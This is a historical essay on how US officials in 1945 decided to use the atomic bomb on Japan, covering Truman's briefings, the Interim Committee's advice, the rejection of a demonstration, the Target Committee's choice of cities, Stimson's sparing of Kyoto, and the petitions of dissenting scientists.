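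Neither man asked Truman whether to use the bomb, where to drop it, whether to warn Japan first or who should give the order. The only new step they proposed was a committee to recommend postwar policy and legislation, which became the Interim Committee. To question the plan for Japan, Truman would have had to raise the subject himself, in a short meeting where he was still learning basic facts such as what plutonium was.

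### How news reached him afterwards

From then on, Truman learned about the bomb mainly from Stimson and Byrnes. Stimson got most of his information from Groves. Byrnes joined the Interim Committee as the president's representative, which might have given Truman an independent source, but Groves told Freed that Byrnes was "the man that we wanted" there. Gosling records that on 6 June Stimson briefed Truman on the committee's conclusions. In a later note, Truman wrote that he had learned at a meeting on 18 June that the test might take place within thirty days (Truman Library, 1945).

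Truman may not have had to approve the Trinity test. *Who Approved the Trinity Test* (Anders, 1988) reports that Department of Energy staff looked into the matter decades later and found no evidence in the published histories that the question of approval ever reached Roosevelt or Truman.

At Potsdam in July, news of the bomb reached Truman through even fewer people. Stimson had left his assistant George Harrison in charge of atomic business in Washington, so that Groves could send Stimson messages through him and avoid the normal staff channels, where officers might have wondered about them. Harrison's first telegram about Trinity, printed in *Department of the Army Files* (Harrison, 1945), was disguised as a medical report: "Operated on this morning. Diagnosis not yet complete but results seem satisfactory". Stimson received it on the evening of 16 July and took it to Truman and Byrnes.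 On 21 July he brought Truman Groves's full account, and he noted in his diary that Truman then spoke of "an entirely new feeling of confidence". On 24 July he brought Truman the expected dates of the bombs.

Historians differ on how much Truman had thought about the bomb before then. According to an essay on the history website Not Even Past, it is unclear how much he absorbed of the two April papers, and the historian Alonzo Hamby, in *Truman and the Bomb*, places the weapon "at the back of Truman's mind" until mid-July. That may understate his interest. According to the diary of Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, Truman told him on 21 May that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin and Churchill until July, when the first device would have been tested. Historians still argue over whether the test determined the timing of the conference, but Truman was at least thinking about the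 bomb in connection with the Soviet Union, as Stimson and Byrnes had encouraged him to. He seems to have understood the military plan less well, since he wrote in his journal at Potsdam that the target would be "a purely military one".

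## Who advised on the bomb's use, and what alternatives did they discuss?

The committee that Stimson had proposed to Truman first met on 9 May 1945. It was called the Interim Committee because it would last only until a permanent organisation took over. It became Truman's main source of civilian advice on how to use the bomb, although nobody had clearly given it that job.

### The Interim Committee

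Stimson was chairman. His assistant George Harrison, the president of the New York Life Insurance Company, took the chair when he was away. The other members were:

- James Byrnes, Truman's personal representative
- Ralph Bard, under secretary of the Navy
- William Clayton, an assistant secretary of state
- Vannevar Bush and James Conant
- Karl Compton, a physicist and Arthur Compton's brother

Byrnes held no government post that spring, but he spoke for the president, so his opinions probably carried more weight than the other members'. Marshall and Groves attended several meetings as guests. Four of the project's scientists advised the committee as its Scientific Panel: Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley.

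The Interim Committee's official task was to report on wartime controls and publicity and to recommend policy and laws for postwar atomic research, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014). The US Department of Energy's history, OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, adds the task of advising on the bomb's use in the war, which the official wording does not mention. Gordon Arneson, the committee's secretary, recalled in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (Johnson, 1990) that Stimson "did not ask their opinion about use" and reserved that question for himself and Marshall. Arneson was speaking 44 years later, and the committee did recommend how to use the bomb, but he may be right that Stimson never asked the members whether to use it. Arthur Compton, who sat with them, thought its use seemed "a foregone conclusion".

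Groves gave a more cynical explanation, saying that the committee existed "not so much to obtain its advice" as to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone. He wanted the public to see a group "well removed from the immediate influence of men in uniform". The members were civilians, but half of them (Stimson, Harrison, Bush and Conant) had already been running or supervising the project.

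The committee spent most of its time on postwar policy. The Truman Library's *The Decision to Drop the Atomic Bomb* lists notes of eight meetings between 9 May and 19 July, and the members discussed the attack on Japan mainly at those on 31 May, 1 June and 21 June.

### The meetings of 31 May and 1 June

Even on 31 May, Japan was one subject among many. According to Burr, the members also discussed the state of the project, secrecy, cooperation with "like-minded" countries, whether to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and what to do about "undesirable scientists". Oppenheimer later testified that much of the talk concerned Stimson's question of whether the bomb offered any hope of "less barbarous relations with the Russians". Marshall suggested inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the Trinity test.

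The members wanted the bomb to have the "greatest psychological effect" on Japan, and they agreed that the best target would be a "vital war plant" with a large workforce, "closely surrounded by workers' houses". The historian Barton Bernstein calls this an uneasy endorsement of terror bombing, because the target was neither wholly military nor wholly civilian. That seems fair, since the members included the houses in their description of the target, and a bomb powerful enough to destroy the plant would also kill the people living around it.

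On 1 June the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, which had helped build the project's plants. The members particularly wanted to know how long another country, above all the Soviet Union, would need to make a bomb. The committee then agreed to advise Stimson that the choice of target was "essentially a military decision", but that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and without warning.

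Official historians later softened the description of the target by leaving out the homes. The U.S. Army's account (1957) refers to "a military target surrounded by other buildings", and Gosling writes of a war plant and "additional buildings".

Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June. They agreed to tell the Soviets nothing about the bomb until a test had succeeded, and to ask for something in return for any atomic partnership, such as a settlement of the disputes over Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria. Stimson also said he was uneasy about the bombing of Japanese cities, because he feared it would damage the United States' reputation and leave no suitable target for the atomic bomb.

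### The case against a demonstration

Lawrence suggested on 31 May that the United States might first show Japan what the bomb could do. Gosling writes that the group discussed a demonstration over lunch and rejected it. Arneson's notes cover 10:00 to 1:15 and 2:15 to 4:15, so they don't include the lunch discussion.

The participants gave most of their reasons against a warning or demonstration later, and it is hard to know which ones they raised during the discussion. The U.S. Army account lists four. Stimson wrote in 1947 that nothing would have been more damaging than "a warning or demonstration followed by a dud". Byrnes feared that if the United States announced the place, the Japanese would move American prisoners there. Only two bombs would be ready by August, and Groves thought it would take two to end the war. The test in New Mexico could not prove that a bomb would explode when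 dropped from an aircraft.

Some of these reasons were better than others. Byrnes's objection applied to a demonstration in Japan, but not to one held before foreign observers in a desert or on an empty island, which Met Lab scientists proposed in the Franck Report in June. The fear of a dud was reasonable for the plutonium bomb before Trinity, but much less so for Little Boy, which Los Alamos was confident would work. The shortage of bombs was a real difficulty, since a demonstration would have used up one of the first two.

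After the Franck Report reached Washington, Stimson referred the question of the bomb's use to the Scientific Panel, which replied on 16 June. Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945), in *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee*, wrote that the first use of the bomb should help to improve international relations, and that they had an obligation to help save American lives. They reported that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. Those who favoured a purely technical demonstration wanted to outlaw atomic weapons and feared that using them now would weaken the American position in later negotiations. Others favoured immediate military use because they expected it to save American lives and improve the prospects for peace. They cared more about preventing war than about eliminating one particular weapon.

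The panel leaned towards the second group. Its members could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They did not describe any demonstration they had considered or explain why it would fail. They also set a high standard by asking whether a demonstration would end the war by itself. The Franck Report had proposed following a demonstration with an ultimatum and, if Japan still refused to surrender, possibly the bomb.

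Officials had asked the panel's four physicists whether a demonstration would make Japan surrender, and the physicists answered without knowing how close Japan already was to surrendering. They acknowledged in their report that they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political and military problems that the bomb raised. In 1954, Oppenheimer said, "We didn't know beans about the military situation." He said they had not known whether Japan could be made to surrender by other means, or whether an invasion was really inevitable. He was speaking nine years later, but the disclaimer in the report supports him.

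On 21 June the committee sided with the panel and again recommended using the bomb at the earliest opportunity and without warning. Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* quotes its recommendation that the target be a military site or arms factory surrounded by or next to houses or other buildings that the bomb would easily damage. The panel had also wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it. The committee adopted part of this proposal, advising Truman to tell Stalin at the coming conference. It also recommended ending Britain's right of consent under the Quebec Agreement.

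The successful Trinity test on 16 July removed much of the fear of a dud. Three days later, four members of the Interim Committee met with Groves and a few other guests. The first item in the notes (Interim Committee, 1945) is a plan for research after the war.

### Marshall's doubts

Two days before the 31 May meeting, Marshall discussed the bomb with Stimson and John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war. McCloy's memorandum is in Burr's collection. Marshall thought that the first bomb might be used against a purely military objective, such as a large naval base, and that the United States should warn people to leave before it attacked any industrial area. He worried about the "opprobrium which might follow from an ill considered employment of such force". The Interim Committee recommended nearly the opposite on 1 June.

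Bernstein sees Marshall and Stimson as caught between an older morality that forbade deliberately killing civilians and a newer one that accepted almost total war. Marshall had doubts but did not formally object, and the planning went ahead.

### The White House meeting of 18 June

Truman called his military chiefs to the White House on 18 June to learn about the plan to invade Japan. *Minutes of Meeting Held at the White House*, by the secretary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (McFarland, 1945), records that Marshall recommended landing on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November. The others agreed, and Truman told them to go ahead and leave the decision on any further invasion until later.

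The bomb does not appear in the minutes. According to the U.S. Army account, because of the secrecy, the strategic planners never considered atomic weapons. One brigadier general who innocently suggested that the Army look into atomic energy came under intensive investigation.

The men at the meeting did discuss the terms of surrender. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, said that insisting on unconditional surrender would only make the Japanese desperate and increase American casualties. Truman answered that he had left the door open for Congress to act, but did not feel he could do anything "at this time to change public opinion". Stimson believed that many Japanese opposed the war and had never had a chance to exert their influence. McCloy's only recorded remark is that it was time to study every way of bringing out that group's influence.

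McFarland then noted that Truman and the chiefs discussed "certain other matters". The editors of the published minutes think this may refer to a proposal to warn Japan about the bomb. Historians depend on McCloy's later recollections for what he said. In Burr's summary of them, McCloy suggested letting Japan keep the emperor as a constitutional monarch and, if that failed, telling the Japanese about the bomb. McCloy recalled that Truman was interested but that Byrnes blocked the idea because he opposed any deal with Japan. In a 1953 book, McCloy wrote that his mention of the bomb "caused a sense of shock even among that select group".

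This story has problems. Byrnes is not on the list of those present, so if he rejected the proposal, he must have done so on another occasion. In the historian Forrest Pogue's version, McCloy opened the subject by asking, "Why not use the bomb?", which does not sound much like a proposal for an alternative. Truman also remembered the meeting differently. In a later note, held by the Truman Library, he wrote that he himself had suggested giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test, and that "that plan was followed".

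Somebody probably brought up the bomb on 18 June, since McCloy and Truman both remembered discussion of it and the minutes do not rule it out. Exactly what McCloy proposed is much less certain. Truman's claim is only partly right. The Potsdam Declaration of 26 July gave Japan a chance to surrender and threatened "the utter devastation of the Japanese homeland", but it did not mention an atomic bomb.

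### Bard's memorandum

Ralph Bard was the only member of the Interim Committee to dissent in writing, and he did so after the committee had finished its advice on Japan. In his 27 June *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb*, Bard (1945) proposed warning Japan two or three days before the attack. His main reason was the position of the United States as "a great humanitarian nation" and its people's sense of fair play.

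Bard also felt that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender. He suggested that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives somewhere on the coast of China after the Potsdam Conference. They could explain what the Soviet Union was going to do, give some information about the bomb, and pass on any assurances Truman wished to make about the emperor. Bard did not think anyone could estimate the chances of success, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out."

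Bard saw little to lose by trying his plan. Stimson and Byrnes would have disagreed, because their objections to a demonstration also applied to an explicit warning: the bomb might fail, and Japan might move American prisoners into the target area. Bard's plan was the most complete alternative that any member of the committee put on paper, and Harrison sent it to Stimson the next day.

It is doubtful that Truman heard of it. Burr reports that the historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence of a meeting at which Truman told Bard that he had already examined the question of a warning thoroughly. Bernstein points to stronger evidence that no such meeting took place, since Bard later denied it and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

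### The emperor and the Soviet Union

The biographer Robert Norris counts six options considered in the spring of 1945, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The United States could use the bomb to support an invasion, demonstrate it before observers, demonstrate it against a military target, attack a military target outright, or attack a city with or without a warning. All six involved using the bomb, and officials mostly discussed the other possible ways of ending the war (a promise about the emperor and a Soviet attack on Japan) in separate papers and meetings. Stimson, Marshall, McCloy and Byrnes were among the few who took part in both discussions.

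Advisers raised the promise about the emperor with Truman several times. Joseph Grew, the acting secretary of state and a former ambassador to Japan, wrote to him on 13 June that failure to clarify American intentions would prolong the war and "cost a large number of human lives". On 26 June Grew, Stimson and James Forrestal, the secretary of the Navy, went over a draft of Stimson's proposal for a warning to Japan at their regular meeting, known as the Committee of Three, according to its minutes (1945). Stimson sent Truman the finished memorandum on 2 July. The memorandum, printed in the *Department of the Army Files*, called for a "carefully timed warning" from the United States, Britain, China and, if it had entered the war by then, the Soviet Union. At Potsdam on 16 July, Stimson pressed the point again in a paper, published by the State Department (1945), that described this as "the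 psychological moment" to begin warning Japan.

Others firmly opposed a promise about the emperor. General George Lincoln, an Army planner, warned in June that terms that seemed to invite negotiation could prolong the war or lead to a compromise peace. Two senior State Department officials, Dean Acheson and Archibald MacLeish, argued with Grew about the promise on 7 July. McCloy, who was helping to draft the declaration, conceded that a promise might cause "repercussions at home", but reported that those who knew Japan best saw little chance of acceptance without one. The draft that reached Truman still included the promise. Cordell Hull, a former secretary of state, objected, and Byrnes, who was already inclined to remove it, may have found Hull's arguments useful. The final declaration did not mention the emperor. Alperovitz thinks that more flexible terms, together with a Soviet declaration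 of war, could have brought surrender without the bomb. Another historian, Herbert Bix, thinks that Japan's leaders would "probably not" have surrendered even with a promise about the emperor.

In the paper that Marshall read to Truman on 18 June, the chiefs also said that Soviet entry "may well be the decisive action" that made Japan give up, either at once or shortly after an American landing. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, replied that Soviet help was desirable but not indispensable. Truman said he wanted to get all the help he could from the Soviets at Potsdam. In the recorded discussion, the participants treated a Soviet attack as an addition to the invasion, and nobody suggested waiting to see its effect before using the bomb. After Trinity, American leaders had less reason to wait. In his diary entry for 24 July, Stimson (1945) wrote that he had told Truman he inferred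 from a talk with Marshall that the United States no longer needed the Russians to defeat Japan.

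## Who chose the target cities, and why was Kyoto spared?

The Target Committee, a group of Army Air Forces officers and scientists under Groves, had been working on the choice of target for five weeks when the Interim Committee called it "essentially a military decision" on 1 June. The Target Committee had settled on three cities on 28 May. Two days later Stimson rejected its first choice, Kyoto, and he spent much of the summer keeping it off the list.

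### Why the planners looked for a city

In 1943 the Military Policy Committee favoured attacking a Japanese fleet. The historian Sean Malloy (2007), in *The Rules of Civilized Warfare*, traces the move away from this target to engineering work at Los Alamos. Physicists there calculated that the blast from a bomb exploding in the air above a fleet would do little damage to the ships. An underwater explosion looked more promising, and Captain William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the laboratory's Ordnance Division, had his staff work on an underwater bomb. In December 1943 Oppenheimer decided that Parsons was pursuing too many designs and asked him to postpone this one. Parsons objected at first but soon agreed.

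That left a bomb that would explode in the air. The aircraft had to drop it from about 30,000 feet to escape the blast, and Parsons doubted that crews could reliably hit a small target from that height. In May 1944 he told Groves that the bomb would explode at the height that would wreck the most "dwellings and factories". The blast would do little damage to bunkers or warships but would be effective against the lightly built houses that filled Japanese cities. According to Malloy, by December 1944 the only question left for Parsons was which city to bomb first.

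Many historians think American leaders chose a city as the target because the fire raids on Tokyo and elsewhere had accustomed them to killing civilians. Malloy objects that Los Alamos had settled on the bomb's design before American airmen turned to deliberate area bombing in late 1944 and early 1945. He is convincing about when the design was settled, but this doesn't show that officials in Washington would have accepted its consequences without the fire raids. Malloy himself thinks the raids made it easier for them to do so.

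### The Target Committee's three meetings

Groves shared the chairmanship with his deputy, General Farrell, according to OSTI. Malloy lists General Lauris Norstad and Colonel Paul Tibbets, who later flew the Hiroshima mission, among the Air Forces members. The Manhattan Project members included the mathematician John von Neumann, the British physicist William Penney and Norman Ramsey, one of Parsons's deputies. Malloy's list includes no diplomats or members of Stimson's civilian staff.

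The committee first met at the Pentagon on 27 April. According to Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, the members wanted the crew to aim by eye, not by radar, which meant waiting for clear weather. They looked for urban areas at least three miles across, between Tokyo and Nagasaki, with "high strategic value", and listed 17 candidates.

The Air Forces were burning down Japan's cities one after another and seemed unlikely to leave many intact for Groves to target. Tokyo was already "practically rubble". Hiroshima was the largest city that the bombers had not hit and did not have on their priority list. The next day someone, probably Groves, marked Hiroshima as the first choice, Kyoto second and Yokohama third.

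The second meeting took place in Oppenheimer's office at Los Alamos on 10 and 11 May. Much of the summary by the Target Committee (1945) is technical. For example, the members had to guess how powerful the uranium bomb would be before they could set its fuse, because the right height was 1,550 feet for an explosion equal to 5,000 tons of TNT and 2,400 feet for 15,000 tons. They preferred to err on the low side, since a bomb that went off 14% too high would lose a quarter of its area of damage, the same loss as for one that went off 40% too low. They also wanted three alternative targets for each mission, so that the crew could switch at the last hour if clouds covered the first.

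Joyce Stearns, a scientist who represented the Air Forces according to Government Executive's *The Federal Employees Who Singled Out Hiroshima for Atomic Destruction* (2015), had looked for places that met three conditions. Each had to be an important target in an urban area more than three miles in diameter, the blast had to be able to damage it effectively, and it had to be likely to remain unbombed until August. He brought five, which the committee graded:

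| Target | Grade | The committee's description |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | AA | A million people; industries moving in from bombed cities; an intellectual centre |
| Hiroshima | AA | An army depot and port in an industrial city; nearby hills that might focus the blast |
| Yokohama | A | Aircraft, machine tools, docks and oil refineries, but very heavy anti-aircraft defences |
| Kokura Arsenal | A | One of Japan's largest arsenals, 4,100 by 2,000 feet, with city buildings around it |
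| Niigata | B | A port of growing importance, with machine tools and oil refineries |

The members recommended the first four, in that order. They attached great importance to psychology. They wanted the greatest possible effect on Japan, and a first use "sufficiently spectacular" for the whole world to recognise the weapon's importance. Kyoto came first partly because they thought its people were "more highly intelligent" and so better able to appreciate the weapon's significance. Hiroshima's size and hills meant that one bomb might destroy a large part of it.

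The criteria conflicted, since a city of great strategic value was unlikely to stay unbombed. The historian J. Samuel Walker, whom Wellerstein cites on Restricted Data, argues that the Air Forces would probably have attacked Hiroshima much earlier if it had been a more important military target. The committee did not insist on a military target, and it agreed that any "small and strictly military objective" should lie inside a much larger area that the blast could damage, so that a badly aimed bomb would not be wasted.

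The members did not take copies of the summary home. Groves, Oppenheimer and Parsons kept them in their offices.

On 15 May the Air Forces received a request not to bomb Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. The request did not cover Yokohama, and American bombers burned much of it on 29 May. The committee met for the last time on 28 May, at the Pentagon, and chose the three reserved cities. OSTI adds Kokura to the late-May list, but the minutes that Malloy quotes list only three cities, and Kokura was not reserved until 27 June.

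At that last meeting the members also agreed to leave the exact aiming point to the airmen, to ignore the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges of the cities, and to try to put the first bomb in the city centre. Malloy writes that when Marshall told Stimson the next day that he preferred to start with a military target, neither man knew what the committee had decided.

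### Stimson rejects the list

On the morning of 30 May, Stimson's assistant telephoned Groves to say that the secretary wanted to see him right away. Groves later recalled that Stimson insisted on seeing the target report and said that he was "the kingpin" on this matter. Stimson made up his mind once he heard the name Kyoto. *Henry L. Stimson and His Visits to Kyoto in 1926 and 1929* (2025), an essay by Joseph Cronin published by Writers in Kyoto, quotes a version in which Stimson then opened the door to Marshall's office, called Marshall in and told him that he didn't like the report. Groves complained that Stimson had "really double-crossed" him by doing this without any explanation.

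Groves told this story long afterwards, and he made it entirely about Kyoto. But in a memorandum to Norstad on the day itself, he reported that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". Malloy therefore thinks they objected to more than one city. He is probably right, because on 16 May Stimson had told Truman that the rules for sparing civilians should apply, as far as possible, to "any new weapons".

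Stimson's broader objection did not last. On 1 June, the day after the Interim Committee settled on a war plant surrounded by workers' houses as the target, he questioned General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, about the bombing of Tokyo. According to Stimson's diary, quoted on Restricted Data, he reminded Arnold of a promise that there would be only precision bombing in Japan. Arnold answered that Japan had scattered its industry among workers' homes, so it was practically impossible to destroy one without the other, and that his men were trying to limit the damage. Stimson recorded no reply, but he told Arnold that the Air Forces must not bomb Kyoto without his permission.

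Stimson brought up the raids again with Truman on 6 June. He said he did not want the United States to "get the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities" or to run out of suitable targets for the atomic bomb. Truman laughed and said he understood.

A week later Groves brought Marshall a new list: Kokura Arsenal, Hiroshima and Niigata. Marshall preferred Kokura, "primarily for reasons other than those presented" in the target descriptions. Malloy takes him to mean that the arsenal was the closest on the list to a purely military target. Two of the three cities that Stimson and Marshall had rejected on 30 May were back on the list within two weeks, and only Kyoto was missing.

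### Groves tries to get Kyoto back

Groves kept trying to change Stimson's mind. His files included a June map with a circle of a mile and a half around a railway roundhouse in Kyoto, the proposed aiming point. A data sheet of 2 July, more than a month after Stimson's refusal, described the city's rail links, its factories for ordnance and aircraft parts, and a new plant that could make about 400 aircraft engines a month. In the interview with Freed, Groves still called Stimson's action a form of "interference", as Wellerstein points out, though he also said that Kyoto should put up a statue of him.

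Groves made his last known attempt to have Kyoto targeted while Stimson was at Potsdam. On 21 July, at his urging, Harrison cabled Stimson that his military advisers "definitely favor your pet city" and would like to be free to make it their first choice. Stimson refused at once. Two days later he cabled Harrison for the names of the targets, "always excluding the particular place against which I have decided", and added that "highest authority", meaning Truman, had confirmed his decision. Harrison replied with Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata, in that order.

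Stimson still went back to Truman on 24 July and repeated his reasons for sparing Kyoto. He wrote in his diary that Truman agreed "with the utmost emphasis", though Truman may have understood the decision differently.

Sparing Kyoto was the only targeting decision in which Truman took a direct part, according to Wellerstein (2023) in *Henry Stimson didn't go to Kyoto on his honeymoon*. He argues that Stimson involved the president because he feared, correctly, that Groves and his subordinates would not accept a civilian's authority over an operational question. The cable of 21 July supports this argument, since it shows that the military was still asking for Kyoto more than seven weeks after Stimson, Groves's superior, had refused it.

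### Stimson's reasons

In his 1947 article in *Harper's Magazine*, Stimson explained that he spared Kyoto because, although it was a target of "considerable military importance", it was also the old capital and "a shrine of Japanese art and culture". Groves remembered him talking about the city's history on 30 May 1945 and giving "a great many reasons" that Groves did not list. McCloy said that Stimson asked him that spring whether McCloy would think him "a sentimental old man" for sparing Kyoto. This story is third-hand but consistent with the other accounts.

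Stimson also cared about the reputation of the United States, and had written to Truman in May that its name for "fair play and humanitarianism" was the world's greatest asset for peace in the coming decades. He thought of Kyoto as a civilian city, and Arthur Compton remembered him describing it as "exclusively a place of homes and art and shrines". This description was wrong, as the data sheet on Kyoto's factories shows, and it contradicts the 1947 article.

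His third reason was the postwar rivalry with the Soviet Union. On 24 July he told Truman that destroying Kyoto would be a "wanton act", and that the bitterness it caused might make it impossible to reconcile the Japanese "to us in that area rather than to the Russians". He wanted a friendly Japan in case the Soviet Union attacked in Manchuria.

Cronin considers this "surely the most important" reason, because Truman and Byrnes would not have supported Stimson without it. It may well be what persuaded Truman. But Stimson had made up his mind by 30 May, and in the diary entries that historians usually quote, he first connects the Russians with Kyoto at Potsdam, when he needed to convince a president who was negotiating with Stalin. Culture and reputation were probably his first reasons. Cronin also suspects that Stimson felt guilty about the fire raids, which he had criticised but not stopped.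 His conversation with Arnold on 1 June makes this plausible, but nobody can prove it.

Stimson first saw Kyoto in 1926, 33 years after his wedding, so the more popular explanation, that he had spent his honeymoon there, is false. The film *Oppenheimer* (2023) made it famous. Stimson married in July 1893, and his letters to his fiancée discuss a hundred-mile canoe trip in New Brunswick, Canada, according to the first part of Cronin's essay for Writers in Kyoto. He and his wife reached Kyoto on the evening of 2 October 1926, on his way home from an official visit to the Philippines. They visited temples and a garden the next day and left that afternoon. He told a friend that they had "duly sacrificed to the Goddess of Sightseeing". In March 1929 they stopped for one more night, only because a storm had delayed their ship and they had to continue to Tokyo by train.

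Cronin traces the honeymoon story to a 1986 memoir by Edwin Reischauer, a former ambassador to Japan. Wellerstein had found no source earlier than a 2002 British newspaper article and thought journalists had made the story up. He accepts that Stimson's pleasant memories may have played some part, but thinks the story trivialises a serious dispute over who had authority to choose the targets.

### How Nagasaki was added

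Nagasaki was among the 17 candidates in April, but the committee left it off its graded list in May, and nobody had reserved it from ordinary bombing. Groves still named only Hiroshima, Kokura and Niigata on 24 July, in the National Security Archive's *Plan of Operations* (1945). He wanted at least three targets, spread out so that bad weather could not cover them all, and called Niigata the least favourable because it lay on the far side of Japan.

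The draft order that reached Potsdam the same day listed a fourth city, Nagasaki. Malloy writes that it was added after Groves finally gave up on Kyoto. This is consistent with Harrison's mention of "four possible spots" on 21 July, when the soldiers still hoped that Kyoto would be one of them. Nagasaki seems to have received far less scrutiny than the committee had given its five candidates in May.

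On 31 July, the headquarters of General Spaatz, the air commander in the Pacific, cabled Washington that prisoners had reported a prisoner-of-war camp one mile north of the centre of Nagasaki (USASTAF 1945). Photographs had not confirmed the report, and the headquarters asked whether it affected the choice of target. A second message raised the same problem for the other cities except Hiroshima. According to Malloy, Groves took it upon himself to answer that the targets would not change, but that Spaatz could bomb Hiroshima first.

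The airmen had by then removed Niigata from the target list because its layout would not show the effects of the blast well. On 9 August they set out to bomb the arsenal at Kokura, found it hidden by smoke from fires in a neighbouring city, and flew on to Nagasaki.

### One city out of the list

Stimson was better placed than any other civilian in the War Department to change the plan. He had followed the project from its early days, he could summon General Groves, who ran it, within the hour, and he saw Truman often. He used this position to save Kyoto, a city of a million people, against Groves's wishes, but not to save Hiroshima or to insist that the Air Forces drop the bomb on something other than a city.

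Stimson was still worried at Potsdam, where he questioned Arnold about the targets on three days in a row. Arnold later recalled that "the killing of women and children" was one of Stimson's concerns. Arnold told him to wait for the result of consultations in Washington. On 25 July Stimson approved an order that listed four target cities.

Part of the explanation may be that Stimson did not know everything. Malloy finds no evidence that Groves ever told him about the decision to ignore the factories and aim for the city centre, and the target reports sent to Potsdam stressed military industry. Malloy also accuses him of deceiving himself, which seems fair, because Stimson had agreed to a target surrounded by workers' houses and knew the bomb would kill the people in them. Knowing more about the aiming points would have made it harder for him to call Hiroshima a military target, but it would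 not have given him a different kind of bomb. Los Alamos had stopped engineering work on the underwater version in early 1944.

The crew themselves chose the aiming point in Hiroshima, the Aioi Bridge in the middle of the city, because its T shape was easy to recognise from 30,000 feet. The explosion destroyed the centre and left the main war plants on the outskirts largely untouched. At Nagasaki the intended target was the downtown residential district, but clouds covered it, and the bomb fell several miles to the north, between two arms factories.

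## What did dissenting scientists ask for, and why did their petition not reach Truman?

Scientists began trying to influence atomic policy about a year before the Target Committee drew up its list of cities. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who joined the work at Los Alamos in 1943, was worried about a postwar arms race. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, he urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to consider sharing the technology with all nations, including the Soviet Union, as groundwork for international control. Roosevelt listened sympathetically but wanted Churchill's opinion, and Churchill angrily turned the idea down. In September the two leaders signed a note rejecting it and agreeing that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Einstein then suggested that he and Bohr write to leading scientists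 in other countries, but Bohr refused because he thought they should follow the wartime security rules. Groves had put him under surveillance all the same, and a security report of February 1944, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Bohr's Safety*, refers to him by his code name, Nicholas Baker.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who were much closer to power, wrote to Stimson that same September proposing a demonstration of the bomb, either over enemy territory or in the United States, followed by a warning that Japan would be next unless it surrendered. *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* (Knebel and Bailey, 1963) quotes the letter. Eight months later both men sat on the Interim Committee when it recommended using the bomb without warning.

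### Szilard's visit to Byrnes

Leo Szilard at first wanted the bomb used. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, he urged Bush in January 1944 to speed up the work because he believed the public would never understand atomic weapons, or accept the sacrifices peace would require, unless somebody used one in the war. By the spring of 1945 Germany was nearly beaten, and he began to ask why the project was continuing.

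Szilard recalled, in interviews taped years later and published as his *Reminiscences*, that he saw no point in asking Groves, Bush or Conant, and that secrecy had left no intermediate level of government where he could take the question. He therefore wrote a memorandum for President Roosevelt that warned of an arms race with the Soviet Union, suggested a delay in using the bomb, and asked for a cabinet-level committee where scientists could present their views. Einstein wrote him a letter of introduction without being allowed to know what Szilard was worried about, and Eleanor Roosevelt gave him an appointment for 8 May. On 12 April Szilard showed the memorandum to Arthur Compton, who said he hoped the president would read it. Less than five minutes after Szilard returned to his office, Compton's assistant came in to tell him that Roosevelt was dead.

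Szilard knew nobody who could reach Truman, but he reasoned that a project so large must employ somebody from Kansas City, near Truman's home. Three days later he had an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary read the memorandum and sent him to James Byrnes in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Szilard went there in late May with the chemist Harold Urey and Walter Bartky, the Met Lab's associate director.

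The meeting went badly. Szilard said that using the bomb might soon make the Soviet Union an atomic power, and Byrnes answered that Groves had told him there was no uranium in Russia. When Szilard questioned whether the United States should test the bomb, Byrnes said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. Byrnes thought a show of American strength might make the Russians easier to deal with in eastern Europe, and he reminded Szilard that Soviet troops were now in Hungary, where Szilard came from. Szilard was "completely flabbergasted" by the idea that threatening the Russians with the bomb would make them more manageable.

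Groves summoned Bartky and complained that Szilard had given a secret document to Byrnes, who, Groves said, did not know how to handle one. The complaint is hard to take at face value because Byrnes was by then Truman's representative on the Interim Committee and, by Szilard's account, had just been quoting Groves on Soviet uranium.

On his way home, Szilard appealed to Oppenheimer, who was in Washington for the Interim Committee's 31 May meeting. Oppenheimer thought the bomb had little military value, but he also thought that telling the Russians before using it on Japan would be enough, because then they would understand. Szilard replied, "They'll understand it only too well."

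### The Franck Report

Compton tried to calm the uproar by appointing a committee in Chicago, under James Franck, to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Its members signed their report to Stimson on 11 June. Byers lists J. C. Stearns as a member, apparently the physicist who had given the Target Committee its list of five cities a month earlier. One published copy of the report lists the chemist Thorfin Hogness instead.

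The dissenting scientists were probably already too late. The Interim Committee had told its scientific advisers that they could tell colleagues it existed, and Compton did so. According to Byers, Compton seems not to have told them that the committee was about to recommend immediate use of the bomb, which it did on 1 June.

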